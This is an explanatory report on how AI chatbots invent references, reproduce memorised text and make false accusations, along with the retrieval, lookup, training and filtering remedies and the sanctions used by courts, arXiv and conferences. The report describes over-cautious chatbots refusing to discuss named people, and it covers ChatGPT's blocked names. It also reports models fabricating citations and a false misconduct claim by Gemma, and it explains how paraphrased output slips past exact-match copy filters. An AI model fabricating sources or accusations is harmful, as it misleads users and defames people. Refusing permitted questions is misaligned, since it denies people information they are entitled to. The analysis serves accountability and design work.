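Farquhar and colleagues withheld the source passages that came with some of their questions, because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study. Retrieval can therefore work very well when it finds the right passage and the question has a short answer. Questions that require combining several papers are a harder test.

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions using passages from research papers. Its store holds 45 million open-access papers, divided into blocks of about 250 words. When a user asks a question, the system collects passages from this store, Semantic Scholar and a web search, and a separate model scores each one for relevance. The language model receives the best ten and drafts an answer with numbered citations to them. It then lists up to three improvements, fetches more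 passages if it needs them, and revises the draft. Finally, it adds citations to claims that lack proper support.

This design prevents most invented references because each citation is a number that points to a passage the software supplied. A program can confirm that the passage exists without interpreting its text. By contrast, GPT-4o without retrieval invented 78% to 90% of its citations when the researchers asked it for recent literature.

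They also measured whether the citations supported the text. Their score combines recall, the percentage of claims that have adequate support from their citations, and precision, the percentage of citations that are both relevant and necessary. If an answer has 60% recall and 40% precision, the score is 2 × 60 × 40 / (60 + 40), or 48.

| System | Computer science | Mixed sciences | Biomedicine | Neuroscience |
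|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary retrieval | 31.1 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o in OpenScholar | 39.5 | 37.5 | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B in OpenScholar | 45.9 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 63.1 |
| PaperQA2, a rival system | 48.0 | 47.2 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

Retrieval raised the scores from near zero, but none came close to 100. The measure penalises missing and superfluous citations as well as false ones, so a score of 40 does not mean that 60% of the citations were false. Still, many claims evidently lacked proper support. PaperQA2 cited more accurately than OpenScholar when both used GPT-4o, although OpenScholar gave more correct answers.

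Miscitation still happens because the software copies the papers' details from a database while the model writes the sentences. To check a sentence, a program has to judge whether the passage supports it, which is much harder than checking that the passage exists. OpenScholar's last step may add to the problem, because the model looks for a citation for a claim it has already written, and the closest match may be a passage on the same subject that doesn't support the claim.

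*Nature* published the work on OpenScholar in February 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Computer science* (2026), OpenScholar's citation accuracy is similar to that of human experts. However, human experts also miscite, and the researchers caution that such systems cannot fully automate literature reviews. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that the work led to the report-writing feature in Asta, a research assistant from the same institute.

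The number of references requested also matters. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested several tools on four topics in cardiology. None invented a reference when asked for up to ten. When asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, 17% of those it gave. All ten came after the 11th reference, and nine were on a broad, emerging topic. The sample is small, but it suggests that a tool may start inventing references once it can't find any more real ones. A product could stop at that point and return a shorter list.

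How a tool produces its references may matter more than how good its model is. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that OpenEvidence was the only chatbot it tested that invented no references. The paper suggests that OpenEvidence may take references from existing medical search systems instead of generating them, though the company has not confirmed this.

### Looking up each reference

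A product can check a reference after the model has written it. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested a tool called clibib, which takes an identifier such as a DOI and fetches the record the publisher deposited. The lookup uses no language model, so the tool cannot invent a page number.

The researchers connected the tool to the models in two ways. In the single-stage version, the model searched the web for the paper, called the tool and wrote the reference, all in one process. In the two-stage version, the model first wrote a reference as usual. Separate software then fetched the official record, and the model used it to correct the reference.

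| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct details, single-stage (two models) | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| Correct details, two-stage (three models) | 83.6% | 91.5% |
| References with every detail correct, two-stage | 50.9% | 78.3% |

The single-stage version also introduced errors into 4.8% of the details that had been right, compared with 0.8% for the two-stage version. The researchers attribute the difference to separating the search from the correction. That may be part of the explanation, but the comparison seems uneven. The two-stage software apparently started from the benchmark's record of each paper's web address or DOI, while the single-stage model had to find the paper itself. A user who has only a vague description of a paper should expect a smaller improvement.

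Lookup fills gaps better than it corrects fabrications. In the single-stage test, it supplied 924 of 1,877 missing details but corrected only 57 of 315 fabricated ones. If the model has confused two papers, it may look up the wrong one and receive an accurate record of it. About 11% of lookups found nothing, compared with 18% in artificial intelligence research, where many workshop papers and preprints have no indexed identifier.

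Searching by title could also replace an invented paper with a real one that nobody meant to cite, if the program accepts the closest match. The two-stage software compares titles by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two, and it rejects scores below 0.3. "Deep learning for protein structure prediction" and "Deep learning for protein function annotation" share three of seven significant words, so they score 0.43 and pass, although they are plainly different papers. The software therefore has the model compare the titles again before it changes anything.

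The safest design may be to keep the model from writing bibliographic details at all. The study cites an experiment by Szeider in which software copied records directly from a computer science database. This produced perfect references for 82.7% of papers, compared with 28.2% when the model relied on web search.

### Training a model to memorise less

Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, so developers remove duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in one widely used collection. Their software searched for long repeated passages and nearly identical documents. Models trained on the cleaned text produced memorised passages about ten times less often.

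Removing duplicates does not prevent all memorisation. A short quotation can remain in thousands of different articles because the software only counts repeats above a certain length. The method also does not stop a large model from memorising some passages after seeing them only a few times.

In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024) changed how models are trained. Training normally adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts every token better. Their "goldfish loss" skips some tokens, for instance one in four, so the model never learns to predict those from the words before them. The preceding words determine which tokens it skips, so a passage has the same gaps each time it appears, and the model cannot fill them in by seeing another copy.

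A model that gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 will reproduce the passage about 60% of the time. If training skips 12 of the tokens and the model gives each of those a probability of 0.7, the chance of an exact copy falls to 0.99³⁸ × 0.7¹², or about 0.9%.

The researchers tested this under extreme conditions by training a model on 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times over. With ordinary training it memorised 84 of the articles word for word, and with the goldfish loss it memorised none. However, the model learns from fewer tokens, so it may need more text or longer training to reach the same quality. A developer also has to use the method from the start, so it cannot repair a model that has already memorised a book. And when the model predicts a skipped word wrongly, it may produce a synonym and then continue with the original passage, which a reader would still recognise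 even though it is no longer an exact copy.

### Blocking copies and tracing them

A filter compares the model's output with a store of protected or public text and blocks long matches. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, has a setting that suppresses suggestions if about 150 characters match public code. Such a filter can be very reliable at finding these matches, since a computer can compare text exactly.

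A filter that blocks exact matches misses text that is only slightly different. For example, a model might turn the invented news sentence "The committee met on Tuesday and voted to close the library by the end of the year" into "The committee met on Tuesday and decided to close the library before the end of the year." Fifteen of the 17 words are the same and in the same order, but the longest unbroken match is six words. A filter that blocks matches of ten words would let the copy through. One that blocks matches of six words would catch it, but would also block many stock phrases that nobody owns.

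This also happens when nobody tries to evade the filter. When a filter blocks the next word of a memorised passage, the model picks another likely word, and the rest of the passage may still be the most probable continuation. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that stopped every exact match above a set length and found that models still produced close copies. Their warning about privacy, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, applies equally to plagiarism.

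Tracing tools show users where an answer matches the training text instead of blocking the match. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace for its OLMo models. It finds the longest and most distinctive stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the trillions of tokens of training text. Within seconds it highlights them and displays the training documents that contain them. A writer can then credit the source or rewrite the sentence.

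OLMoTrace also misses paraphrase, because it looks for exact matches. A match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that document, since the same words may appear in many places or be easy to guess. The greatest obstacle is that most companies, unlike Ai2, do not publish their training text, so outsiders cannot build an equivalent tool for ChatGPT or Gemini. Those companies could offer one themselves, but it would also show copyright owners what the companies had used.

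### The Gemma withdrawal

Safeguards against false accusations could start by requiring a source. When a draft accuses a named person of a crime, software could check whether the cited page contains the same accusation against the same person, and withhold the claim if it does not. An incident at Google suggests that even a basic check would help.

Blackburn (2025), a US senator from Tennessee, complained to Google on 30 October about Gemma, a family of models that developers can download. When asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma falsely said that a state trooper had accused her of sexual misconduct during a 1987 election campaign. She wrote that neither the accusation nor the trooper existed, and that the campaign took place in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to supposed news articles, but they led to error pages and unrelated stories. An automatic check of the links would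 have given good grounds for blocking the answer.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for building AI applications, the day after the letter. The company said in a statement that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions, according to TechCrunch coverage reprinted by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*ICYMI in TechCrunch*, 2025). Developers could still use the model through Google's programming interface.

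The withdrawal made casual users less likely to see the false claim, but it did not change the model. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, notes that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of products, and puts downloads at more than 200 million. Google cannot recall those copies. Anyone who runs the weights alone does so without the search tools, filters and blocks that a company adds to its own chatbot.

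Blackburn reported that Gemini did not make the accusation when asked the same question, and argued that this proved the harm was avoidable. The result does suggest that Google could prevent this particular answer. But one question cannot show how often Gemini makes false accusations about other people, and Starbuck alleges in his lawsuit that Google's products made many about him. Blackburn also blamed bias against conservatives, but the letter mentions false claims about only two, which is too few to establish bias without a comparison with people of other political views.

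Checking sources would not prevent every false accusation, because the source itself can be fabricated. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) reports that an article on a website full of AI-generated text quoted the Oxford professor Reuben Binns on a subject he had never commented on. A program that only checked whether the quotation appeared on the page would have approved it.

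### Correcting one claim or blocking a name

After people complain, the company could keep a list of the claims that have been refuted and check whether each new draft implies one of them. The check would compare meanings, much as Farquhar and colleagues' software does when it groups answers. This would catch the same accusation in different words, and the chatbot could still discuss the person. The check would miss a new accusation, such as the "kingpin" claim in Keene's case. The company would also have to investigate each complaint, or people could use the list to suppress true stories about themselves.

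OpenAI used a cruder method, blocking certain names. At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name David Mayer came up. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The block on Hood's name seems to have been the earliest, since a reader reported it to Techdirt about a month after Hood threatened to sue in 2023.

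The block appears to have been a simple rule outside the model. ChatGPT would begin an answer, then delete it and display an error message. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that ChatGPT also failed when the user gave the name backwards and asked for it the right way round, so the rule must have examined the output as well as the question. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, found that any question whose answer was his name triggered the block (Berkman Klein Center, 2024).

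Such a rule is easy to add, but it hides facts that would help the person who complained. Fortune, for example, cited Hood's lawyers as saying he was never charged, so an accurate answer would have served him better than an error message.

Blocking a name affects everyone who shares it. If one of 500 people called David Mayer has a grievance, the block also stops the chatbot from discussing the other 499. None of them could have used ChatGPT to improve a CV with their name at the top. Entrepreneur noted that users could not continue the conversation after the error, so a passing mention of the name in a long document would have ended the work.

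Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the rule was for, if it was for anyone. One candidate is a historian who died in 2023 and had once been confused by official agencies with a Chechen terrorist who used his name as an alias. OpenAI restored the name within days, saying that one of its tools had flagged it by mistake. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that ChatGPT still would not say the other names.

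Not everyone on the list had wanted their name blocked. Turley told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. Zittrain had made no known complaint. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had explained publicly how to ask OpenAI to delete personal data, and Techdirt suspects that the company responded to his own request by blocking his name.

Techdirt considers such blocks unsustainable and would rather hold users responsible if they publish a chatbot's falsehoods without checking them. That would cover a journalist who prints a false accusation, but it wouldn't help Wolf River Electric if customers cancelled their contracts because they believed a false AI Overview, since those customers published nothing.

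### When one remedy works against another

A model that stays close to its sources tends to invent less but copy more. A filter that blocks copying forces the model to reword what it retrieves, which can change the meaning. If a regulator "alleges" fraud, for example, the model may write that the regulator "found" fraud, turning an accurate statement into a defamatory one. For accusations, a short quotation with a link to the source is probably safer than either unmarked copying or paraphrase, and a well-designed filter would allow it.

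Removing duplicates may also make a model invent more facts. If Kalai and Vempala are right, a model is most likely to invent facts of a kind that often appear only once in its training text. When developers delete repeated copies of a document, some facts that appeared many times will appear only once. The increase may be small, because important facts usually appear in many different documents, but it would mainly affect obscure people whose details come from a single page that other websites have copied.

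Being too cautious about accusing named people can also cause harm. If a company tunes its chatbot to avoid every accusation, the chatbot won't tell a charity whether a job applicant has a fraud conviction, or tell a voter what a court decided about a candidate. It will give the same refusal whether the person is guilty or innocent. The charity might take the refusal as a hint that the applicant has something to hide, and the safeguard would then harm an innocent applicant even though the chatbot said nothing false.

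## Checking practices and rules in courts, science and publishing

No safeguard catches every invented reference, copied passage or false accusation, so whoever publishes a chatbot's output has to check it. Courts, conferences and preprint servers increasingly punish those who don't, but it is less clear whether the punishments work.

### Checking a reference

A reader can check a reference by searching for the source in an index that does not depend on the chatbot, such as a library catalogue or a court database, and comparing the title, author, date and identifier with the index entry. The next step is to open the source, find the passage that is supposed to support the claim, and search for any quotation word for word. The text around a quotation also matters, because judges and scholars often quote an argument in order to reject it.

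In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two judges of the High Court of Justice examined a document from an English housing dispute. The document, in which a trainee barrister argued that a council had to house a homeless man while it reviewed its decision about him, included an invented reference and a miscitation. She denied using AI tools for her research, and the court did not establish where the errors came from, but chatbots make the same kinds of errors.

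| Step | The case *El Gendi v Camden* | Section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Find it in an independent index | The National Archives has no such case | The Act exists |
| Match the details | The citation number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates | The section number is right |
| Open it | There is nothing to open | The text is in the government's database |
| Compare it with the claim | Not possible | The barrister wrote that the Act "requires" a council to provide housing, but its wording is "may" |

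Someone who looked up only the citation number of the fake case *El Gendi* would have found a genuine High Court judgment. A web search for the name could also mislead, because by the time of the hearing the fake cases appeared online, though only in an earlier judgment that exposed them and in reports about it.

The barrister later named a real case that she said she had meant to cite, then conceded that it was about a different subsection. Replacing a fake reference with a real one on the same subject can therefore still leave a miscitation. Only the last step catches the error about the Act, yet that error decides the argument, because "may" gives the council a choice.

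Software can do the first two steps, but a reference it fails to match needs further checking because it may still be real. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from two academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through an automatic checker. It matched 93 with confidence and flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works, but their references had faults such as a missing identifier or a title from a different version of the paper.

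### Checking for copying

One way to check for copied wording is to search for several distinctive phrases of about eight words from each page, in quotation marks, both on the web and in a database for the field. Unusual comparisons work well for this, unlike stock phrases. A plagiarism detector covers more of the text.

To look for a borrowed idea, a checker can describe the problem and method in one sentence, list other terms a specialist might use, and search for those. For a proposal about "estimating confidence from the spread of repeated outputs", searching for "uncertainty", "consistency" and "hallucination detection" should turn up the work of Farquhar and colleagues on comparing several answers. It also helps to read review articles and ask someone who works on the subject.

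Such a search can find a source but can't prove that none exists, so it is worth telling readers which ideas came from a chatbot. Anyone who recognises an idea can then name its source.

### Checking an accusation

An accusation needs a primary record to support it, such as a judgment, a charge sheet or a regulator's order. A news summary can help find the record but should not replace it. The checker then has to confirm that the record is about the same person by comparing details such as age, address and employer. A shared name is not enough, as the confusion between the two men named Battle showed.

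The writer next needs to find out how far the case went, including any appeal, because a complaint, a charge, a settlement and a conviction are different facts. In Sergii Grybniak's case, the writer could report the SEC's allegation and the settlement, but not a court finding of fraud.

Before publishing an accusation, a publisher should put the exact claim to the person accused and allow reasonable time for a reply. The person may point to a document the checker missed, and in England the request helps show that the publisher made reasonable enquiries. If no record supports the accusation, it should not be published. Attributing it to the chatbot would not help, because of the repetition rule in English law.

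### Why a second chatbot is a weak check

A second chatbot can check references quickly, but it misses many fakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 references are fake, and the second chatbot approves 95% of the real ones and 40% of the fakes. It would approve 855 real references and 40 fakes, so 4.5% of the approved references would be fake. Checking the same references against a catalogue that lists 95% of the real works and 1% of the fakes would leave one fake among 856 approved references.

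The 40% is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect a high figure. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so several of them will rate a fake as plausible if it combines a well-known author with a likely title. Asking the same chatbot again is worse, as the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered. A second chatbot is more useful if it searches for the source and gives a link, because the reader can then open the source and rely on that instead.

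An index is also a weak check if, like Google Scholar, it takes some of its entries from other papers' reference lists. Tay warns that Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which many academic search tools rely on, could also include fake records. A tool would then retrieve the fake record and cite it correctly. Citations in five papers don't prove that a work exists, because four of the papers may have copied the reference from the first. The checker needs to see the work itself, on the publisher's site or in a library.

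### What checking costs

Suppose a chatbot drafts a literature review with 40 references and saves its user six hours. At one minute each, looking up the references takes 40 minutes. Reading enough of each source to confirm the claim it is cited for might take 15 minutes, or ten hours for the list, which is four hours more than the chatbot saved. But a conscientious researcher would have read those sources anyway, so much of the saving came from skipping work that the review needed.

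Checking takes little effort when an answer is hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a half-remembered title, a case number or a quotation in a searchable document. It is also easy when the user knows the subject well. Official guidance for English judges, quoted in the High Court of Justice ruling, says AI tools can serve as a reminder of "material you would recognise as correct" but are a poor way to find new information.

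Summaries of long documents take a lot of work to check, because finding what a summary leaves out means reading the whole document. Checking originality also takes a lot of work, as Gupta and Pruthi's study showed. So does checking negative claims, such as that no court has ever decided a question.

If the user skips the check, someone else may have to pay to have it done. Haringey's lawyers searched for five non-existent cases and brought in a barrister to help. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge made a lawyer pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations.

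### Lawyers' duties

The High Court of Justice held in *Ayinde* that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. The sources it named were the government's database of legislation, the National Archives, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The duty extends to lawyers who rely on a colleague's AI research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must also take practical steps to ensure their lawyers comply, and courts may ask what they did.

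English courts can criticise a lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, refer the matter to a regulator or begin proceedings for contempt, which carries up to two years in prison. Deliberately deceiving a court can amount to perverting the course of justice, which carries a maximum sentence of life. Contempt requires that the lawyer knew the material they submitted was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so a careless lawyer is more likely to face a costs order and a referral.

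In *Ayinde*, an earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. The High Court decided the case met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because the facts would have been hard to settle in a summary hearing.

American federal courts mostly rely on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which is much older than chatbots. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. A judge who finds a breach may impose a penalty no greater than is needed to deter repetition.

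Outcomes vary a good deal. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over false AI citations. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it. The New York judge who awarded the $39,000 had also imposed sanctions that ended the case, which can hurt a client who did nothing wrong.

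Some judges also want an explicit promise from lawyers. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI text against traditional sources. New Law Journal reports that in England the appeal judge Colin Birss has suggested future pleadings may need a similar certificate, and the Civil Justice Council has set up a working group on AI.

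A certificate adds little to a lawyer's existing duty, though it may warn people who do not know that chatbots invent cases. Certifying that the work was checked also makes more sense than certifying that no AI was used, since a lawyer may not know. The barrister in *Ayinde*, for example, said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were.

### Evidence produced by AI

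Invented precedents appear in legal arguments, but separate rules govern what a party may offer as evidence. In the United States, expert testimony must meet the reliability tests in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a possible gap in which a party could present a program's conclusion through a witness who only ran the program and does not know how it works.

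A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same tests to such output. The party offering it would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The May 2026 revision would ordinarily require an expert for this, as well as notice to the other side. The committee did not send this version out for public comment. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

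The draft would make it hard to use a chatbot's opinion as evidence, for example on whether two signatures match. In its explanatory note, the committee tells judges to consider whether anyone can reproduce the output and whether tests have validated the system in similar circumstances. A chatbot's output may be hard to reproduce because the answer may differ each time. But the rule would not cover false testimony in a brief like the one in New Mexico, because a brief is argument, not evidence.

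The committee has also drafted a rule on fabricated recordings, images and documents. Anyone challenging an item would first have to produce evidence that AI had fabricated it, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee is holding this draft in reserve because few courts have faced the problem. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported dealing with deepfakes.

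### Preprints, conferences and journals

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who submit unchecked AI output. According to the statement, which FlowingData (2026) reprints, arXiv will ban authors for one year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the output. Such evidence includes hallucinated references and remarks the chatbot left in the text, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

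arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Banned authors can apply for reinstatement after the year, and the peer-review condition applies only in some cases, typically for three papers. All co-authors who agreed to appear on the paper usually share responsibility for it.

In 2026, the chairs of the language technology conference ACL rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, because the final versions cited non-existent works. Software flagged possible fakes, and people then confirmed each one. The association's executive later decided that the authors must go through the normal resubmission process, so they are delayed rather than banned.

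An independent analysis found hallucinated references in at least 53 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, Jessica (2026) asks whether the organisers should retract such papers or let the authors correct them, and what one fake reference implies about the rest of a paper.

A fair penalty for fake references would depend on how many there are and whether the argument relies on them. Dietterich says that if authors did not check the AI output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That seems too strong for a single fake in a background paragraph. *GhostCite*, cited by Tay, surveyed 97 researchers, and 41.5% said they copied BibTeX references without checking them, so a fake can enter a paper whose experiments are sound. Tay also mentions a retracted Springer Nature article in which 12 of the 14 references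 reportedly did not exist, and there it is reasonable to distrust the whole article.

Journals' rules on AI mostly concern disclosure. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (published in PNAS in February 2026), He and Bu (2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it, two allowed it without mandatory disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy.

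### Whether the rules change behaviour

He and Bu estimated the share of AI-assisted writing from the words used in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. The share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. In a separate sample of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 about one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed statistical signs of it.

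The first result is weaker evidence of failure than the paper's title suggests. Nearly all the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing, so the growth did not break their rules. He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they could not compare the same journal before and after adoption.

Few papers disclosed AI use. Two-thirds of those that did appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of the journals had such policies, so the policies had no obvious effect on disclosure. Some undisclosed use may have been allowed, because policies can exempt light editing. These figures do not measure how often papers contain invented references.

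Conferences provide some evidence that rules alone are not enough. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the machine learning conference ICML rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on using language models. At ACL, the 100 or so papers reached the final stage even though the organisers had already rejected others for the same fault.

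The evidence from courts is mixed. The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell during 2026, but he mainly credits better models and tools. Some lawyers, including the one in Alabama, reoffend. A week after the costs hearing in *Ayinde*, another judge learned that other documents by the same barrister cited non-existent cases, though the barrister may have written them before the hearing.

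No study has yet isolated the effect of a penalty on invented references. Researchers could run the same software on arXiv papers from before and after May 2026, and on papers from a server that did not change its rules. If the rate of invented references halved on arXiv but fell by a tenth on the other server, the ban would probably have caused part of arXiv's drop.

### Penalties, screening or a duty on the makers

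Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed arXiv's ban as a measure against paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of dubious papers. But she told Times Higher Education that science has many rules and few ways of enforcing them (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv's staff could judge thousands of cases a year and answer the appeals. He argued that authors will have little reason to change if arXiv pursues only a few cases.

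A rough calculation supports Richardson. Suppose an author's unchecked list has a 10% chance of containing a fake, arXiv catches 2% of such papers, and the author would give up 200 hours of work to avoid a ban. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.02 × 200 = 0.4 hours, or 24 minutes, which is less than the 40 minutes it takes to look up 40 references. If arXiv caught 20%, the expected loss would be four hours, and checking would be worthwhile.

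Automatic screening could raise the chance of detection, but people have to deal with the false alarms. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged about one conference paper in six, and 90% of those had no confirmed fake. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026. At the same rate, the software would flag about 5,000 papers a month, and checking each for ten minutes would take more than 800 hours. It would take less time to show authors the flagged references when they submit and ask for a link or a scan of each. Honest authors could usually respond in minutes, and a false response would be much better evidence of misconduct than a bad reference.

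Screening for AI-written prose is a poor substitute for checking references. NeurIPS used a commercial detector on its 2026 position papers, rejected 178 of them (18.4%) and requested evidence of human work for another 123. That may enforce a rule about who writes the text, but it doesn't detect fake references, which can appear in human-written papers and be absent from machine-written ones.

The best argument for placing a duty on chatbot makers is that a company can add an automatic citation check once for all its users. The check would also protect people who do not realise they are reading AI output. The duty suits invented references better than the other failures, because a company cannot compare a summary with a trial record it has never received, or ask an accused person for a response.

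The judges in *Ayinde* compared a lawyer who relies on AI with one who relies on a trainee's work, and held the lawyer responsible either way. The comparison works for the lawyer's duty to the court, but a trainee who invents cases can lose their career. When a court fines a lawyer for citing cases a chatbot invented, the company that made the chatbot pays nothing and has a reason to fix the problem only if customers leave.
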